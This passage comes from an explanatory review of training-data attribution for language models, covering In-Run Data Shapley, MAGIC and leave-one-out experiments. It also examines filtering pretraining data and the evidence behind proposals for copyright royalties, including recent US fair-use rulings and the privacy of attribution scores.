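Here $m_{t-1}$ and $v_{t-1}$ are the running averages of the gradients and squared gradients before the step, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are weights set by Adam's averaging, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The division applies to each parameter separately. The term with $g_t(z)$ is the ordinary In-Run score with every parameter rescaled. The term with $m_{t-1}$ is the same for every example in the batch, so an example with a zero gradient would get credit for it. This shared term conflicts with the null player axiom but doesn't affect the ranking within a batch.

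GPT-2 Small trained at 95% of normal speed while these scores were being calculated (87.9 examples per second, compared with 92.4) and used almost no extra memory. The simplified scores had a correlation of 0.98 with those from the exact formula, and 0.75 over the first ten steps, when Adam's updates are largest.

Ding and colleagues report several correlations as evidence that the optimizer matters, and these come from different comparisons:

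| Correlation | What Ding and colleagues compared |
|---|---|
| 0.06 | Classic Data Shapley values for a model trained with SGD and for the same model trained with Adam |
| 0.11 | In the abstract, SGD-based scores and true contributions under Adam; the matching experiment appears to compare scores from two separate runs, one with each optimizer |
| 0.84 | SGD-based scores and the measured effects of single Adam steps, within one Adam run |
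| Above 0.99 | The Adam version's scores and the same measured effects |

(The introduction gives 0.74 for the SGD-based scores instead of 0.84.) The 0.84 is the relevant figure for Wang and colleagues' work, because they too scored an Adam-type run with the SGD formula. The SGD-based scores are clearly less accurate, but they are still far from useless. The two lowest figures compare separate training runs, which can disagree even with the same optimizer, as Wang and Jia found when they changed only the random seed. Without a similar comparison between two Adam runs, we can't tell from the 0.06 how much of the disagreement is due to the optimizer.

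Ding and colleagues also tested whether the Adam version helps in practice. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to tell positive from negative sentences using 5,000 examples from the standard SST-2 dataset. Removing the lowest-scoring 10% of examples gave 88.8% accuracy, compared with 87.0% for removing a random 10%. With 20% removed, the advantage shrank to 0.35 percentage points, or about three of the 872 test sentences, and with 30% removed it was 0.8 points.

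When they repeated the test with SGD for both scoring and training, accuracy was lower throughout, and they take this as evidence against SGD-based scores. But SGD also gave lower accuracy with random removal, so it was the worse way to train this model. The scores' advantage over random removal was larger with SGD, at 2.6 to 5.2 points. A fairer test would use SGD-based scores to remove data and then train with Adam.

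The Adam version did better in their other test. They trained DistilGPT-2, another small language model, on Wikipedia text, rewrote one of its training passages and checked where the original ranked among about 1,000 candidates. For light paraphrases, its average rank was 7 under the Adam version and 150 under the SGD-based score. For text that only shared the passage's topic, the ranks were 69 and 233.

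### Measured effects of removing data

Measuring what happens to a language model when one example is missing from pretraining takes two full training runs that are identical except for that example, and none of the tests so far did this. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, ran this experiment with GPT-2 Small, training 32 models on 2.5 billion tokens of web text. At step 200 of 9,536, they replaced one of the 256 texts in the batch with a text containing a 194-token passage. In one version the passage was about Jimmie Nicol, whose name appears four times in the training data, in another it was about an invented person, and in a third it was random characters. A fourth set of models trained on the original batch. They repeated all four versions with eight random seeds, and models with the same seed were identical up to the change.

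Fifty steps later, the models had clearly learned the passages. To isolate this effect, Speck and Shepard compared models that had seen one of the two prose passages with models that had seen the other. Models that had seen a passage had a lower loss on it, by 0.039 for the invented person and 0.044 for Nicol, and the difference had the same sign for all eight seeds. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect a difference for either passage. For the invented person, the experiment had a good chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.025, so the original effect had almost certainly shrunk. For Nicol, the limit was 0.079, so an effect of the original size could have remained undetected.

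Speck and Shepard's experiment gives a concrete case in which an example's In-Run credit would outlast its effect, although they did not calculate In-Run scores. If the passage itself were the validation text, the example would keep its credit for the drop in loss at step 200 even after the model had forgotten the passage. Changing that single text also moved the final parameters away from the original path, to 44% of the distance between models with different seeds, whatever the text contained, but the models differed little in performance on held-out text. Speck and Shepard studied one model size, one pair of prose passages and one point in training, and they added the analysis of learning and forgetting after seeing their main results.

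The effect of removing a single example is not easy to predict, even when averaged over random seeds. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a test that trained GPT-2 Small 2,550 times on a small set of Wikipedia text, removing 50 examples one at a time and repeating each removal with 50 random seeds. Estimates from LoGRA, a method that estimates influence functions from compressed gradients, had an average correlation of 0.36 with the measured effects.

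Much more accurate predictions are possible for a specific model. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, fix the starting parameters and the order of the batches, so that the final model depends only on which data it trains on. They then give each training example a weight $w_i$ in the loss, where 1 means that the example is present and 0 that it is missing. The final loss on a test example becomes a function $f$ of all the weights, and near the full dataset it is approximately

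$$f(w) \approx f(\mathbf{1}) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i} \, (w_i - 1)$$

Removing a group of examples should therefore change the loss by minus the sum of their derivatives. Each derivative has to account for everything that happens after the model sees the example. MAGIC calculates the derivatives exactly by working backwards through training. At each step, it calculates how a small change to the parameters or to Adam's running averages would change the final loss, then uses this to calculate how much each example in the batch affected that loss. Data Value Embedding also works backwards, but uses approximate Hessians.

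Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC's predictions by repeatedly removing a different random 1% of the training data, retraining and measuring the loss. On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model that they fine-tuned to follow instructions, it was 0.97, while TRAK and a modern version of influence functions did no better than guessing. The comparison is somewhat unfair to TRAK because TRAK predicts average behaviour across random seeds. MAGIC's accuracy fell as the share of removed data grew towards 20%, because its formula is a straight-line approximation.

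The main drawback of MAGIC is that each test example takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, so a hundred test examples would take as much as several hundred training runs. A developer who needs only the total loss on a validation set can run the calculation once for the whole set, but that still adds far more computation than the first-order In-Run score, which slows training by 7%. *Bergson* (2026), an open-source library that includes MAGIC, also has a tool for checking attribution scores against hundreds of retraining runs. A similar check of the In-Run score should be feasible on a small model, and it would show how much accuracy the In-Run score gives up by using less computation.

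MAGIC also requires smooth training: a small change in an example's weight must not cause erratic changes in the result. Many standard training setups don't meet this condition. Ilyas and Engstrom found that they could often meet it by training for a few hundred steps first and treating the resulting model as the starting point. But the method then can't assign any effect to the data used in those steps, which could include an example seen as early as Speck and Shepard's passage.

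## Findings on language-model pretraining data, and the copyright argument

Unlike MAGIC, the In-Run score takes little enough compute to use during pretraining. Wang and colleagues scored the texts in pretraining runs on the Pile, still treating AdamW as if it were SGD. They used the scores to clean the data, to track how much credit different kinds of text received as training progressed, and to argue that the owners of training data deserve royalties.

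### Removing harmful texts

To test filtering, Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 for 20,000 steps on a random part of the Pile and scored each text by its effect on the loss over the Pile's validation set. The run covered about 320,000 texts, at 16 per step, and about 16% of them had negative second-order scores. The researchers removed these and trained a new model on the rest for 10,000 steps with the same settings. It reached a test loss of 3.75 in about 25% fewer steps than the original run. Filtering also made the loss fall markedly faster for Pythia-410M.

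Some of the removed texts were obviously useless. Many from PubMed Central, a collection of medical papers, contained only blank space, and others were strings of meaningless digits or symbols. But some texts with negative scores looked normal, and Wang and colleagues suspect that these differed too much from the validation set. Each text's score depends on very few training steps, probably just one, so some texts may also have scored below zero by chance.

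The saving of 25% doesn't count the computation used in the scoring run. The cleaned model reached the target loss within 10,000 steps, so the original needed at most about 13,300, and filtering saved at most 3,300. Finding the texts to remove took 20,000 steps, and computing second-order scores slowed training to less than half its normal speed. Filtering this way therefore saves computation overall only if the developer reuses the cleaned data, for example to train a much larger model. Wang and colleagues don't report whether a small model's scores are useful for a larger one. The test also covers only the start of pretraining, since their full runs last 500,000 steps.

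The paper doesn't report a run with a random 16% of the texts removed. This probably matters little, because a model that sees each text about once would just get a different random sample. A simple filter that deletes blank pages and strings of digits would be a more useful control. The only other method tested was influence functions, which also sped up training, but slightly less.

In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared attribution with simpler ways of choosing pretraining data. They picked web pages for a short final phase of training a one-billion-parameter model, then measured its average accuracy on seven sets of questions. When the model had already trained for 30,000 steps, random pages gave 49.8%. Choosing pages whose gradients resembled those of a reference text gave 50.3%, as did choosing pages that shared words with it. A classifier that rates how educational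 a page is gave 50.6%. The classifier needed only 7% more computation than random choice, while comparing gradients needed 11 times as much. They didn't test the In-Run score, which compares gradients with far less computation, but their results suggest that a developer should try a simple classifier first.

A developer can avoid the separate scoring run by dropping low-scoring examples from each batch before the model learns from them. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, did this to make Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, better at summarising conversations while fine-tuning it on general instructions. At every step, they scored each example by the dot product of its gradient with the gradient of held-out conversation summaries, which is the first-order In-Run credit without the learning rate. They then updated the model using only the higher-scoring half of the batch.

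The best version, which ranked the examples separately for each layer of the network, reached a perplexity of 5.11 on the summaries, compared with 6.31 for training on everything. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so the loss was about 0.21 lower. However, training on everything made the model gradually worse at summarising, so part of the gain may come from learning less from unsuitable data. Dropping a random half of each batch would have tested this, but Liu and colleagues compared only their two selection rules and full training. Fine-tuning for one task is also an easier case than pretraining, because the developer knows what the model is for.

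### Timing and subject matter

Wang and colleagues measured how credit changes during training, using a passage from a mathematics paper as the validation text. For each part of the Pile, they added up the second-order scores of its texts over the first 10,000 steps. Papers from ArXiv, an online research archive, soon received most of the credit, far more than their share of the data. A physics paper full of equations scored highly, while a local news page about coronavirus testing in San Diego scored low.

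General web pages helped during the first few steps. Their total credit then turned negative and eventually settled near zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that such pages teach grammar and common knowledge, which a model needs first, and that specialised text matters more later. This explanation is plausible, but they say the pattern holds whatever the model's eventual task, and the experiment used a single mathematical passage. The score also leaves out delayed effects, so the result doesn't show that web pages are useless after the first few hundred steps.

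Another test checked whether the score finds training texts of the same kind as the validation text. Wang and colleagues took validation text from 16 parts of the Pile in turn and counted how many of the 1,000 highest-scoring training texts came from the same part, adjusting for its size. They compared the In-Run score with influence functions and with BM25, a search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. Some of the results, where higher is better, were:

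| Part of the Pile | In-Run, second-order | Influence functions | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv | 50.0 | 41.7 | 44.8 |
| GitHub (computer code) | 29.0 | 17.9 | 18.8 |
| Wikipedia | 18.9 | 5.5 | 18.6 |
| PubMed Central | 31.1 | 26.9 | 53.7 |
| FreeLaw (court opinions) | 16.9 | 5.7 | 72.6 |

The second-order In-Run score beat influence functions in 15 of the 16 parts. BM25 beat the In-Run score in 11, lost in four and tied in one. BM25's lead was largest for court opinions, probably because they share so much vocabulary. So someone who only wants to find similar documents can usually use BM25, which needs no access to the model. But the most helpful training text for a passage needn't come from the same source, so this is a weak test of whether a method assigns credit correctly.

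### The paraphrase test

The copyright argument rests on an experiment with three training texts: a Wikipedia article about a band called OAG, a CNN article about Barack Obama's election in 2008, and a page from Princeton's website about the chemist Carl Bosch. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI, to write several variations on each one. These ranged from a piece that contained the original passage to one on a merely similar topic. They used each variation as validation text and checked where the original ranked among about 320,000 training texts. The average ranks were:

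| Variation | BM25 | Influence functions | In-Run, first-order | In-Run, second-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the original passage | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heavier paraphrase | 1.6 | 39.3 | 32.3 | 32 |
| Similar topic | 20,917.3 | 292 | 145.6 | 141.6 |

For the OAG article, the variation on a similar topic was a story about a classical violinist who discovers jazz. Originals at this level ranked in the top 0.05% by In-Run score, but word matching ranked about 20,000 other texts above them. Wang and colleagues conclude that a text can contribute to a model's output even if the model hasn't memorised it. On their project page, they add that copyright owners should have a certain royalty share in generated content even if it doesn't look like their work.

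Jiao and colleagues provide some independent evidence that comparing gradients detects more than shared words. They traced facts a model stated back to the training texts that supported them, after changing names in those texts so that word matching would no longer find them easily. For a one-billion-parameter model, comparing gradients placed 49% of the supporting texts in the top 50, compared with 31% for BM25, a word-matching method.

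The paraphrase test is less convincing. GPT-4 wrote the similar-topic variations in the same conversation as the closer paraphrases, so it could imitate the original. The CNN article starts with newspaper headlines on the morning after Obama's victory, then describes people weeping with joy and a gracious opponent. GPT-4's variation is about the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling on same-sex marriage, but it has the same structure and opening words. The original may therefore have ranked highly because of its structure and style as much as its topic.

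Rankings based on gradients can also change a lot when only the wording of the validation text changes. Gu, Pang and Shen (2026), in *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, made five versions of the same validation data that differed only in wording or format, and used each to select the top 5% of a fine-tuning dataset. With TracIn and a seven-billion-parameter model, on average only 49% of the examples selected with either of two versions were selected with both. For one of the five benchmarks, the figure was 28%. Three source texts are too few to average out this kind of variation. In Ding and colleagues' similar test with another small model, the SGD-based score did much worse on text that shared only the topic.

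Even if the ranks are reliable, a high rank doesn't mean a large share of the credit. Wang and colleagues found that most scores were close to zero and a few were much higher, but they didn't report what share the three originals received. A text with 100 times the average credit would have a share of only about 0.03%. For the variations on a similar topic, an average of about 140 other texts ranked above the original. If rank determined payment, most of the money would probably go to people whose work GPT-4 had not been asked to imitate.

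### The argument for royalties

The argument also depends on the moral or legal premise that contributing to a model gives the owner a right to be paid. US copyright law contains no such general principle. It protects how a work expresses something, but others are free to use the work's topic and facts. The violinist story would not infringe the copyright in the OAG article merely because the article had a high score.

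Wang and colleagues say that copyright disputes usually concern output almost identical to a protected work, and they want to widen the discussion. But US courts have also been considering whether companies may copy works for training, whatever the model later produces. The companies' main defence is fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market.

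In June 2025, two federal judges accepted the fair-use defence for training language models on books, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* explains that these decisions depended on the facts of each case. The judge in *Bartz* also treated training separately from Anthropic's storage of pirated books.

In September 2026, a federal appeals court ruled against Ross Intelligence, a startup that had built a legal search tool using material derived from the headnotes, or summaries of legal points, in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*, this was the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. The court stressed that it was not deciding a case about generative AI, but lawyers expect its reasoning to be tested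 in such cases soon, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports. Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance, a group that represents copyright owners, titled his article on the ruling *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026). Whether AI training can be fair use was still unsettled on 5 November, according to Williams's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

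The Ross decision supports Wang and colleagues on one point, that a company can infringe copyright while developing a product even if what the product shows its users doesn't resemble the protected work. But Ross lost because of what it copied, and an In-Run score can't show whether copying was fair. At most, the score might help a court judge how useful the copied material was.

### Royalties by contract

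Owners and developers can also agree to share revenue without first settling whether training infringes copyright. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, propose a contract of this kind. (Jiachen Wang is the first author of both this paper and the In-Run one.) The players in their game are copyright owners, and the utility of a group $S$ of owners is

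$$v(S) = \log \frac{p_S(x)}{p_\emptyset(x)}$$

Here $x$ is something the deployed model generated for a user. $p_S(x)$ is the probability that a model trained with the data of the owners in $S$ would generate the same thing, and $p_\emptyset(x)$ is the probability for a model trained only on public-domain data. If $\phi_i$ is the Shapley value of owner $i$, that owner's share of the royalties is

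$$\frac{\max(\phi_i, 0)}{\sum_j \max(\phi_j, 0)}$$

If A and B in the first worked example were owners, their Shapley values of 3.5 and 1.5 would give A 70% of the royalties and B 30%. The developer could keep part of the revenue to cover the cost of training.

Wang, Deng and colleagues tested the formula by treating five parts of the Pile as if each had a single owner, and fine-tuning Pythia-410M on different combinations of them. For a medical abstract, PubMed Abstracts had the highest value, and PubMed Central also had a high value. The proceedings of the European Parliament had a negative value, so their owner would get nothing.

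The formula's shares always add up to 100%, so data owners would divide the full royalty even for an image to which their data contributed very little. Wang, Deng and colleagues tested the formula with four owners of artworks or logos. When they requested images based on material that none of the four owned, the shares came out almost equal. They regard this as fair because it favours no one. Making the total payment depend on the utility of all the owners' data together would avoid paying the full royalty for such images.

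Calculating the shares requires training a model on many combinations of owners' data, so Wang, Deng and colleagues expect the scheme to work best with a handful of owners. They mention In-Run Data Shapley as a way to reduce the computation. It could handle many more owners, but it would divide up a different quantity, the immediate drops in loss during one run. It also needs the validation text before training, when the outputs that users will pay for don't exist yet. A developer could perhaps use a sample of what people had asked an earlier model to write.

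The order of training would also affect the payments. Wang and colleagues found that the average credit per text shrinks towards zero as training goes on, so two equally useful articles could earn very different royalties just because one was used earlier. This would mostly average out for a newspaper with thousands of articles, but not for someone who had written only one. Diehl and Wilson (2025) argue more broadly, in *The Surprising Amount of Arbitrariness in Shapley-Value Data Valuation*, that Shapley values for data depend on many practical decisions that have little to do with the learning task. In their view, this threatens the fairness that is supposed to justify using them.

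A contract would still depend partly on the law, because the owner of a work has less bargaining power if a developer may legally train on it without permission.

### Privacy of the scores

A royalty scheme would have to tell owners something about their scores, and scores can reveal private information. In *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation*, Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran (2026) point out that a distinctive score can show that someone's record was in the training data or is unusual. Differentially private training reduces this risk, partly by adding noise to the updates.

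After such training, a developer can tell owners the first-order scores of their own records without exposing anyone else's records. The calculation uses only the owner's record, the validation text and the model's parameters at each step, which the noise already protects. The second-order formula also uses the gradients of the other examples in the batch, so Fu and colleagues replace their sum with the noisy update. Neither approach makes it safe to publish the scores of the whole training set, because each score is computed directly from a private record.

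The added noise also changes which training examples get the most credit. Fu and colleagues trained a small CIFAR-10 classifier with and without noise and compared the 100 highest-scoring images. Only about 40% were the same under the modified second-order score, and about half under TracIn.
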